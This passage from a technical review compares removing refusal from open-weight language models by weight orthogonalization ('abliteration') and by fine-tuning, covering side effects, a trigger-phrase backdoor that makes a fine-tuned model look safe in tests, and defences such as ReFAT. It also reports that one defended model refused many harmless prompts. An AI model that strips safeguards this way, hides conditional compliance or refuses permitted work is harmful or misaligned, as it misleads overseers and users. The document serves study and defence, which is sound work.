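The main dispute is over whether refusal has more than one dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions, which suggests that it does. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis directions with no negative weights. The same study showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, since removing one can change how the model uses another.

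A cone does not by itself explain why refusal survives. The search selects directions whose removal suppresses refusal, so removing any one of them should work to some extent. For a cone to explain the survival, another direction must still produce refusal after the first is removed. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that their optimised directions worked better than difference-in-means, so refusal may survive simply because r is a poor estimate of the best single direction.

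Other results also suggest that refusal spans several dimensions. Piras and colleagues reported that removing several directions suppressed refusal better than removing one. Labunets (2026) found that training a small OLMo-2 model on more varied refusal openings spread refusal-related changes in activations over more dimensions and made removing a single vector less effective. Young mentions this as a possible reason why Olmo-3.1-32B kept so much refusal, but he did not measure the number of dimensions in that model.

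However, Joad and colleagues (2026) found several distinct refusal directions, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a single dimension was enough to steer refusals triggered by safety concerns. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported an intermediate result for Llama 3 8B, in which one dominant direction governs refusal and smaller perpendicular directions, including one related to role-play, adjust it.

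Steering results, however, are weaker evidence about whether refusal survives an edit than about what can cause it. If a model had two independent routes to refusal, strengthening either one would make it refuse, so refusal would look one-dimensional in steering experiments, but removing it would still require blocking both routes.

In Young's tests, which bear more directly on removal, the edit with up to four directions left less refusal than the plain single-direction edit on all ten models. Using a single direction perpendicular to the harmless average left even less on seven of the ten, so the choice of direction seems to matter at least as much as the number of directions. But some of those seven margins are only a few points, and Young notes that his version of the multi-direction method may understate its effectiveness.

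ARA, which can change each matrix's output along as many as 50 dimensions, left less refusal than the single perpendicular direction on Gemma-4-31B (0.6% against 40.4%) but more on Qwen3.8-27B (40.4% against 14.0%). If newer models simply spread refusal over more dimensions, ARA should have done better on both.

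## What else changes in an edited model?

Most edited models score about as well as their originals on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but some score much lower. The edit also changes some behaviour not obviously related to refusal.

### Why the edit should have side effects

The edit removes everything the model represents along r, including anything unrelated to refusal. Because r is computed as a difference in means, it captures whatever differs on average between the harmful and harmless prompts. In the 2024 paper, the harmless prompts include requests for a speech or a rewritten sentence, while the harmful ones concern topics like fraud and assault. So r could also contain some of the difference in topic, a graver tone, or part of the model's general readiness to help, and the edit would then weaken those too.

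The edit removes a share of each harmless feature's squared length equal to the square of its cosine similarity with r. In a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, this share averages 1/4,000 for a feature pointing in a random direction, but it is a quarter for a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.5. We should therefore expect the edit to preserve most abilities and damage the few things that the model represents in directions close to r.

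Young points to another source of damage, the harmless offset along r discussed earlier. Ablation destroys information by removing the differences between harmless prompts' activations along r. It also shifts all these activations by their average component along r, which destroys no information but may give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Making r perpendicular to the harmless average prevents the shift but not the loss of information.

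### Benchmarks in the 2024 paper

Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 models on six benchmarks before and after the edit. Scores on five of the six hardly changed. The average change, calculated here from the published scores, was −0.5 points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), −0.3 on ARC (school science) and −0.8 on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). The researchers could not distinguish most of the individual changes from noise.

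Two models were exceptions. Qwen 7B fell 6.3 points on GSM8K, from 48.1 to 41.8, and 2.0 points on MMLU. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Without Qwen 7B, the average loss on GSM8K would be 0.3 points. The other three Qwen models ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 0.8, so the problem does not seem to affect the whole family.

The sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood. Scores on it fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points (3.2 on average). If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries. The models come from only five families, so they are not 13 independent tests, but chance is still a poor explanation.

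Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA is close to the subject of refusal because its question categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Their example is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B's answer disputed the premise. The edited version's answer included a caveat that there was no definitive proof, then gave reasons why a government might hide the truth. Disputing a premise is a mild way of declining a request, so r may well contribute to it.

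However, the edit does not entirely remove this habit. When the researchers asked the edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and explained why the Earth is round. One test of the explanation is whether the lost points are concentrated in the sensitive categories. If scores fell just as much on questions about everyday misconceptions, the explanation would be weaker, and the edit might be damaging something closer to factual accuracy.

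### Loss on ordinary text

Benchmarks count right and wrong answers, so they can miss smaller changes. Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token, and lower is better. Arditi and colleagues measured it on three kinds of text for the unedited model, the model with ablation, and the model with the whole difference-in-means vector subtracted at one layer instead. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

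| Text | Unedited | Ablated | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.348 | 2.362 | 2.469 |
| Replies in the Alpaca dataset | 1.912 | 1.944 | 1.912 |
| The unedited model's own replies | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |

On its own replies, the unedited model gives a typical token a probability of 82%. Ablation lowers this to 81% and subtraction to 64%, although both suppress refusal about equally well. Across all 13 models, ablation raised the loss on the models' own replies by an average of 0.02 and subtraction by 0.31. Subtraction raises the loss more because it moves harmless activations as far as harmful ones, even though harmless activations have a much smaller component along r, as the earlier two-number example shows.

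The results on the Alpaca replies are less clear. In four of the 13 models, all from the Llama families, subtraction left a lower loss than ablation did. The test on a model's own replies is also biased towards the unedited model, which wrote them and so assigns them high probability. Almost any change to the weights would raise this loss, even one that made the answers no worse, so the loss is a better measure of how much the model has changed than of how much it has been damaged.

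### Larger losses in later comparisons

In a 2025 comparison of four tools, Young found that changes in GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model. The standard error of a single score was 1.23 to 1.38 points, so the gain could easily be noise, but the loss is too large for that. The model with that loss went from solving about 71% of the problems to about 52%, a relative drop of 26.5%.

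Two of the tools edit the model in a single pass, without searching for settings. They lowered GSM8K scores by an average of only 0.13 and 0.28 points over three models. The 18.81-point loss must have come from another tool or from Zephyr-7B-beta, the only other model in the benchmark tests, because no gain was large enough to offset it in either average.

Mathematics was the most sensitive ability in that comparison. Young attributes this to small errors early in a calculation, which carry through to the final answer. If a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 96% of the time, it solves 72% of such problems. If the edit lowers accuracy on each step to 92.5%, the model solves only 54%. The score falls by 18 points, while a multiple-choice test that depends on recalling a single fact would show only the 3.5-point drop.

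The 2026 study of older and newer releases found smaller losses. Young used five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding, and none of the 42 main edits lowered the average score by more than the 4.2 points mentioned earlier. Individual scores changed more. For example, OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on the coding test MBPP after ARA, the gradient-based edit, but that loss alone lowers the five-benchmark average by only 2.6 points. Differences of one or two points on a single benchmark are within the noise.

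Removing more refusal doesn't necessarily reduce a model's abilities more. The four published edits that left less refusal than Young's own kept average benchmark scores within 1 point of the original models' scores.

The three sets of results come from different edits and different tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with benchmark scores | 13, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | 4 of the study's 16 | 10, with 4 to 32 billion |
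| Edit | One direction, full strength, all writing matrices | Four tools at their default settings | Five methods, with settings chosen by search |
| First-token KL divergence | 0.014 to 0.092 | 0.043 to 1.646 for the tool that searches | At most 0.1 during the search |
| Reported change | GSM8K: −6.3 to +1.5 | GSM8K: −18.8 to +1.5 | Average of five tests: −4.2 to +0.9 |

The wide range of KL divergences in 2025 is probably part of the explanation, since some of those edits changed the models' behaviour on harmless prompts far more than the other two studies allowed. Young also ran the 2025 benchmarks with weights rounded to 8 bits, and the 2026 benchmarks at 16 bits. The 8-bit rounding applied to the original models too, but an edited model may tolerate it less well.

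The 2024 tests may understate the damage. Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's practice of giving models the questions without a chat template. But r comes from the template tokens, so a test without them may miss some of what changes in a normal conversation. The 2026 tests used the template but with reasoning switched off, so they don't measure how much the edit damages long chains of thought, where errors can accumulate over more steps.

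### Why a small KL divergence does not rule out damage

Both the 2024 selection procedure and the 2026 search rejected edits that changed the next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts, but both measured the change only at the first token of the reply. The KL divergence between two models' complete replies is a sum with one term per token, each averaged over the replies the original model might give, and the first-token figure is only the first term. If both models begin the answer to a coding question with "Here", that term can be close to zero even when the programs that follow are quite different.

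Young tested how well first-token KL divergence predicts damage in 56 edited models. Its rank correlation with the change in average benchmark score was −0.03, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. The two largest losses, of 21.4 and 8.1 points, both came from the corrected edits of post-norm models described earlier, whose KL divergence was within the limit of 0.1.

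The 2024 figures show the same pattern. Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B had the highest KL divergences of the 13 models, 0.092 and 0.091, but lost only 0.3 and 0.7 points on GSM8K. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points with a divergence of 0.069. However, all of these edits had to stay within the same limit on divergence, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The results do not show that a divergence of 1 or 2 would be as harmless as one of 0.05.

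A measure that covers the whole reply correlated more strongly with the benchmark change, at −0.48. Young took the original models' replies to 350 harmless prompts and averaged ln p(original) − ln p(edited) over the tokens, which measures how much less probable the edit made them. This is the same quantity as the rise in loss on a model's own replies in the 2024 paper. It ranged from 0.003 to 0.068 in that paper and from 0.004 to 0.279 in the 2026 study.

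Some of the higher values may reflect the intended effect of the edit. Most of the 350 prompts come from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. When the original model's reply is a mistaken refusal, a successful edit should make it less probable. Even for ordinary answers, a lower probability can mean only that the edited model would word the same answer differently, so we shouldn't expect the values to correlate perfectly with ability.

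### Willingness and ability

Removing refusal doesn't give a model new knowledge or skills. The edit subtracts r rᵀW from W, and r comes from the model's own activations, so the edited model can only use what it had already learned in training.

The share of requests a model completes is the share it attempts times the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose an edit raises attempts from 10% to 90% of requests, and the model succeeds at 30% of the tasks it attempts. The share it completes then rises from 3% to 27%. Removing refusal entirely would raise it only to 30%, and it will be lower if the edit also damages the model's skill.

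An attack success rate can blur this distinction if the classifier counts a confident but useless answer as a success. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, the edited Gemma 7B answered a request for bomb-making instructions without refusing, but Llama Guard 2 labelled the answer safe. The answer followed the wording of the request but contained nothing dangerous.

Several researchers have measured compliance and task success separately. The figures here come from Young's review of their work. In *Ablating Safety* (2026), David and Gervais removed a single direction, which raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), Carleo and colleagues asked edited coding models to insert vulnerabilities into programs. The models complied, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

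*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) tested jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a refusal, on models aligned to refuse harmless topics, where answers are much easier to check. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. That figure is the worst result among jailbreaks in general, not an estimate for weight orthogonalization, whose benchmark losses are usually far smaller. But it shows that a method can completely remove refusal and still leave the model's answers nearly worthless.

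A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether an edited model can give competent help with harmful requests. A capable model that loses little in the edit can, because it keeps its existing knowledge, but a weak one may comply with every request and get most of the answers wrong.

### Changes on tasks that involve no refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported that in preliminary experiments the edit did not seem to change a model's chat personality or its behaviour outside refusal. According to Young's review, however, the later paper *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that the original models never refused. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) found that the edit did not remove a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script of the question. Removing refusal may therefore not make a model more neutral.

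*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a less expected effect. The researchers used Lindsey's 2025 test to study whether a language model can report a disturbance to its own internal state. They computed a steering vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "bread" or "justice", and added one to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. They briefly described the experiment to the model, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In control trials they injected nothing. Another language model judged the answers.

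The researchers suspected that safety training suppresses positive answers by teaching models to deny having thoughts or internal states. To test this, they ablated the refusal direction, following Arditi and colleagues, and reran the experiment at the same steering strength.

| Gemma 3 27B | Unedited | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
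| Reports an injection and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Detection rose by 53 percentage points and false alarms by 7.3. If ablation had only made the model say yes more often whatever its internal state, the two would have risen by similar amounts. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so ablation didn't just return the model to how it was before post-training. Ablation had similar effects in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

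The edited model may report more injections only because it needs less evidence to do so, not because it senses them better. Suppose the model compares an internal signal with a threshold, and the signal follows a bell curve that an injection shifts upwards by 1.8 standard deviations. A threshold that gives 7.3% false alarms then catches about 64% of injections. Raising the threshold until it catches only 10.8% reduces false alarms to about 0.1%. These rates are close to those of the edited and unedited models, respectively. This calculation isn't from the paper, but it suggests that a lower threshold alone could explain the change. Among the injections it reported, the model named the concept correctly 43% of the time before ablation and 38% after, which also fits this explanation.

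The researchers similarly conclude that the ability was already present and that the model's ordinary behaviour hides most of it. They traced detection to a circuit that produces "no" by default and allows "yes" when earlier features respond to a disturbance. This circuit survives refusal ablation. They could also raise detection without changing r. Training a single bias vector increased it by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, with no increase in false alarms.

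The main comparison used a steering strength of 2, although the unedited model performs best at 4. At higher strengths, the ablated model began to lose coherence, which the researchers call "brain damage". An edited model may therefore be less robust to further interference than the original. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this, because they add nothing to the model's activations.

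## How does the edit differ from removing refusal by fine-tuning?

Researchers were removing refusal by fine-tuning in 2023, the year before weight orthogonalization appeared. Both methods are cheap, and both can remove nearly all of a chat model's refusal. Unlike orthogonalization, fine-tuning usually needs example answers, can teach the model other things, and sometimes works without access to the weights.

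### How a fine-tuning attack works

A fine-tuning attack uses the same supervised training that teaches a model to refuse, except that the target replies to harmful requests now comply.

Several groups showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can remove refusal. According to Arditi and colleagues, Lermen and colleagues found that training on malicious examples was enough to undo a model's safeguards, and teams led by Yang and Zhan found that it reduced general ability only slightly. Yang's team also saw accuracy fall on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which all 13 orthogonalized models lost points. Because two such different methods have the same side effect, it probably comes from losing refusal rather than from the projection itself.

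Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through the company's interface. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5.

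| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful (best run) | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca (everyday requests) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (everyday requests) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting percentages differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the same attack on Llama 2 took five updates to the weights. Because ten examples could weaken safety training that had used thousands or millions, Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively superficial changes to a model.

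### Harmless data can weaken refusal too

The last two rows of the table describe fine-tuning that could weaken refusal by accident. A company could make a chat model refuse less just by training it on ordinary requests and good answers to suit its own product. Even training on the replies in Alpaca, the dataset that supplied the harmless prompts for computing the refusal direction, weakened refusal in both models.

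Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusal. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. The other is that training a model to be more helpful may work against its training to be harmless. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that refusal generally weakened more when the researchers made larger updates or used fewer examples per update. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. The researchers suspect that safety training had covered these subjects less thoroughly, although a bias in the pretraining text could also explain the difference.

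The effect still appears in later models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmless data and measured an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. However, they tried many training settings and kept those that gave the most harmful model, so 0.35 is closer to a worst case than to what a well-meaning developer should expect.

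### Fine-tuning attacks on more recent models

Earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks each used different data, settings and measures. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against the same nine kinds of tampering, eight of them forms of fine-tuning. They ran 40 trials for each model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

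On every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on harmful examples averaged 0.82. The most effective attack, which adds jailbreak techniques to the training examples, scored highest on 14 of the 21 models but averaged only 0.84, so an attacker gains little by using it instead.

The larger models were no more resistant either. In a smaller test with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

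The accuracy limit kept broken models from counting as successes in the search. Without it, the most harmful fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B answered 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%. The nine attacks do not include weight orthogonalization, so the study does not show how it compares with fine-tuning.

### What each method needs

Fine-tuning usually needs answers to harmful requests, while the edit needs only prompts sorted into harmful and harmless. For their fine-tuning test, Arditi and colleagues had another model with a low refusal rate, Mistral 7B Instruct, write five replies to each harmful request. They kept one reply that contained no refusal phrase and that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe, and dropped the request if no reply qualified. This left 243 pairs of requests and replies. The training itself was easy, but they describe building a good dataset of this kind as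 a non-trivial effort.

The two methods do differ in the data they need, but by less than this suggests. A more compliant model can write the harmful answers, as their own test shows. Public datasets can also supply them, and Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from one. Fine-tuning doesn't strictly need harmful answers either. The ten obedience examples contained none, yet they worked about as well as ten harmful ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo and better on Llama 2. The researchers tested these models with the same framing used in training, but that framing had not made the original models comply.

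Fine-tuning also needs gradients, which take extra memory but in practice added little time. The fine-tuning run on Llama 3 8B took about ten minutes on one A100 graphics card, and finding a refusal direction in a model of that size took about five minutes on different hardware. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* supports both methods on one machine with eight H100 cards, for models with up to roughly 300 billion parameters.

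The edit can be harder to set up than fine-tuning on an unfamiliar model. In that toolkit, fine-tuning needs no extra configuration because training software computes the gradients for any standard model. For refusal ablation, someone has to specify which modules write to the residual stream, and newer designs can have extra ones that are easy to miss. Once a tool supports a model, its users don't need to know which modules these are.

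### Access through a company's interface

Some companies have let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads example conversations, the company trains a private copy, and the customer sends it requests without seeing the weights. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Such fine-tuning is an exception to the rule in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that only open weights let a user change the parameters.

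Weight orthogonalization cannot be done through a fine-tuning interface that accepts only conversations. Computing r requires access to the model's internal activations, and the edit requires access to the writing matrices. Someone could upload examples that push the model towards compliance, but the training would determine how the weights change.

The company also keeps some control, because it can inspect the uploaded data, mix in safety examples, test the finished model and withdraw it. These checks were weak in 2023, when OpenAI's screening let through all 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing and expected it to make changes, so their results do not show what such an interface would allow today.

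### What each method changes in the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A cheaper form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and learns a correction to each of a chosen set of matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. Arditi and colleagues used corrections of rank 16, so B had 16 columns and A had 16 rows. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, B and A together contain 128,000 numbers to fit by training.

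Weight orthogonalization fits the same formula, with B = −r and A = rᵀW. LoRA on the same matrices, the embedding included, could therefore in principle learn exactly this edit. But training has no particular reason to arrive at it. The loss falls whenever the target replies become more probable, regardless of which change to the weights achieves this. (The comparison of the two formulas here, and the example below, follow from the algebra and do not come from a source.)

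Suppose a module's inner vector is z. The edit changes its output by

−r (rᵀWz),

which always lies along r and depends only on how much the module was already writing there. LoRA changes the output by BAz. At rank 16, this can lie along any combination of 16 learned directions, which can differ from matrix to matrix, and its size can depend on features of z that have nothing to do with r.

The earlier worked example used r = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). For a new inner vector z = (2, −3), the module's output is Wz = (−4, 3). This output has no component along r, because −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the edit leaves it unchanged. A learned correction with B = (1, 0) and A = (1, 0) adds the first entry of z to the first entry of the output, giving (−2, 3). This correction has rank one, like the edit, but it adds a new vector, (2, 0), to an output that the edit leaves unchanged.

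Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a style, new facts or a skill while it removes refusal, whereas the edit adds no knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also make compliance conditional. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. The share of replies with the top harmfulness score was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The model would have appeared almost as safe as the original in a safety test that lacked the phrase. Weight orthogonalization removes r from every output regardless of the prompt, so it gives no comparable way to hide the change.

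The two methods also differ on base models. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so the edit has nothing useful to remove, and they would still be bad at following instructions after it. Fine-tuning can teach them to answer. Hossain and colleagues included base models among their 21 models, and the base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up with scores similar to those of the chat models.

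It is less clear what fine-tuning does to the refusal direction itself. The modules might write less along r when they process a harmful request, or they might write as much as before while later modules stop responding to that signal. Arditi and colleagues cite early evidence that fine-tuning leaves many of a model's internal mechanisms in place. In one study, Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then undid the training by rescaling a small number of MLP weights. But that training added a safeguard instead of removing one, so the study is only indirect evidence. Measuring the activations' component along r in a fine-tuned model would be a more direct test.

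### The comparison on Llama 3 8B

Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3 8B, using the 243 pairs for fine-tuning. The table adds the fine-tuned model's losses to those given earlier, along with refusal scores (from stock phrases) and safety scores (from Llama Guard 2).

| | Unedited | Ablated | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Safety score | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
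| Loss on web text | 2.348 | 2.362 | 2.382 |
| Loss on Alpaca replies | 1.912 | 1.944 | 1.626 |
| Loss on the unedited model's own replies | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.273 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the refusal phrases. Llama Guard 2 classified fewer of the fine-tuned model's replies as safe, which could mean that this model answered harmful requests more directly. The ablated model may more often have answered without giving anything harmful, as the edited Gemma 7B did when asked about a bomb.

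However, the gap between 0.15 and 0.08 may not mean much. If these scores come from the same 100 requests as the paper's main test, the difference has a standard error of about 0.045, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also used Llama Guard 2 to choose the training answers, so the fine-tuned model learned from replies that this classifier had already labelled unsafe. This gives the model an advantage when the same classifier scores its answers.

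The two methods differ more clearly in how much they raise the loss. On the unedited model's own replies, fine-tuning raised it by 0.078 and ablation by 0.018, so the probability of a typical token fell from 82% to 76% after fine-tuning but only to 81% after ablation. On web text, both increases were small, though fine-tuning's was again larger.

On the Alpaca replies, fine-tuning lowered the loss, and the probability of a typical token rose from about 15% to 20%. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the Alpaca replies resemble the Mistral replies they used for fine-tuning. If so, the model learned some of Mistral's style as well as its willingness to answer. This would also help explain why the fine-tuned model assigned lower probability to replies it had generated before fine-tuning. These two changes in probability do not show that the model became less able.

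This was one fine-tuning run on one model. The comparison also favours the edit, because the researchers chose r partly for how little removing it changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, but fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, with no similar check. Adding some of the model's own harmless replies to the training data might have kept its style closer to the original.

### A second comparison, on answer quality

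*The Safety Gap Toolkit* tests both methods on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its fine-tuning attack used 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. To check for damage, the researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers.

Fine-tuning typically lowered these ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The edited models' ratings stayed very close to those of the original models. Accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions hardly changed under either method, so testing only with such questions would not have revealed the difference.

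Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the ratings, so the harmful content does not seem to have caused the drop. A small training set may have changed how the models phrase their answers or how much detail they give. The ratings come from a single judge model and one kind of question, and they do not distinguish wrong answers from short or blunt ones.

A more careful attacker might avoid much of this loss. Hossain and colleagues found fine-tuned models that scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT while keeping most of their MMLU-Pro accuracy. StrongREJECT gives specific replies higher scores, so those models must still have been able to write detailed answers. But MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and the trivia results show that such tests can miss a decline in written answers. The two studies also used different training data, and neither measured trivia answers after a search for the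 best settings.

### Does the edit make removing refusal much easier?

Arditi and colleagues accept that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusal from open weights, but they do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing them, because people already knew how to remove refusal by fine-tuning. The ease of fine-tuning supports this, since anyone who could already manage a ten-minute training run gained little from a second method.

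The opposing argument concerns people who could not fine-tune a model. They can make the edit without harmful answers or any knowledge of training. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against the edit and treats harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat. It notes that the edit needs only a small set of prompts and that open-source tools automate it. Young describes a tool that also chooses the layer, strength and direction automatically. If many more people can run such a program than can fine-tune a model, even a small drop in the skill required could matter.

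But fine-tuning has become easier as well. Hossain and colleagues cite both LoRA and abliteration as reasons tampering is increasingly accessible. This argument depends on how many people would remove refusal with the edit but could not, or would not, do it by fine-tuning. The comparisons above do not measure this, because they test models rather than users. A study that gave both methods to novices and recorded who succeeded would be more informative than another comparison of refusal scores.

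The argument about skill also leaves out the easiest option for a novice, which is to download a model that someone else has already modified and use neither method. The edit may matter more by helping the people who publish these models, since it saves them from collecting answers and, if the trivia results hold more widely, gives them a better model. This seems a stronger objection to the word "marginally" than the argument about novices, although it depends on a quality difference that careful fine-tuning might remove.

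The advantage may also be smaller on recent models. Some versions of the edit leave a lot of refusal in some of these models, whereas Hossain and colleagues found an effective attack for every model they tried. These studies used different models and measures, so they do not show that fine-tuning is now more reliable, but they are a reason to try it if the edit fails.

Arditi and colleagues made their judgement in 2024, when they considered the danger from misuse of existing models relatively low, but they warned that it could soon become significant. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 85% in the largest, while removing safeguards raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Removing refusal by either method is therefore more dangerous in a more capable model,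 but this does not by itself increase the risk that the edit adds beyond fine-tuning.

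## Can a model be trained to resist the edit?

Developers can train a model to keep most of its refusal after the edit, at least in published tests, which mostly used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who designed the defences. Ordinary fine-tuning can still remove refusal from the protected models.

The edit works only if the attacker's estimate of r is close to a direction the model uses for refusal, and if refusal depends on that direction so heavily that little refusal remains once it is removed. A defence can therefore make the direction harder to estimate or make refusal depend on it less. If a defence only makes estimation harder, the model still relies on the same direction, and an attacker with a better estimate could remove it. Reducing the dependence may leave r as easy to find as before, but removing it then has little effect.

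Either way, the developer has to apply the defence before releasing the model. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, points out that anyone who has the original weights can edit those instead.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

The most direct way to reduce refusal's dependence on r is to ablate r during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT, a method by Yu and colleagues, does this at random. Brugere and colleagues list its published settings as ablation with a probability of one half, applied to the last three quarters of the layers. The training program recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because r changes with the weights. The loss on the ablated steps falls only if the model can refuse without r.

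DeepRefusal, by Xie and colleagues, also fine-tunes a model under random ablation. ART, by Kuo and colleagues, has the same goal and is added to an existing defence against fine-tuning. According to Young, ReFAT cut the success of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and DeepRefusal cut it by about 95%.

Later tests of ReFAT were less favourable. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, attacked a released ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. Directional ablation with difference-in-means succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% on the unprotected model. But when an automated tool tried 200 weight edits, the best succeeded on 85.3%, close to the 88.7% achieved on the unprotected model. The ReFAT model had also become overcautious, answering only 60.4% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, while the original answered 94.8%.

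Brugere and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes a model's resistance depend on the estimate used in training. The gap between 4.4% and 85.3% fits that explanation. Young cites another result that fits it, from a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training changed where the model represented refusal but didn't spread it over more dimensions.

### Teaching the model to explain itself

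Most chat models refuse in a short, formulaic sentence. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this pattern concentrates refusal in one easily removed signal. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each reply contains a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers and fine-tuned three small models on the mixture.

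The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused, according to a judge model.

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Extended refusal | Extended refusal, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The edit lowered refusal by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9.1 points in the protected ones. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, scored the protected models between 89.3% and 94.6% after the edit.

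The edit did more damage to the protected models than to the unprotected ones. It lowered the protected Llama 2's MMLU score by 4.6 points and the smaller protected Qwen's by 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the unprotected versions. It also left 10.9% of the protected Llama 2's replies incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's other abilities. Such entanglement would itself be a defence, since an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works well.

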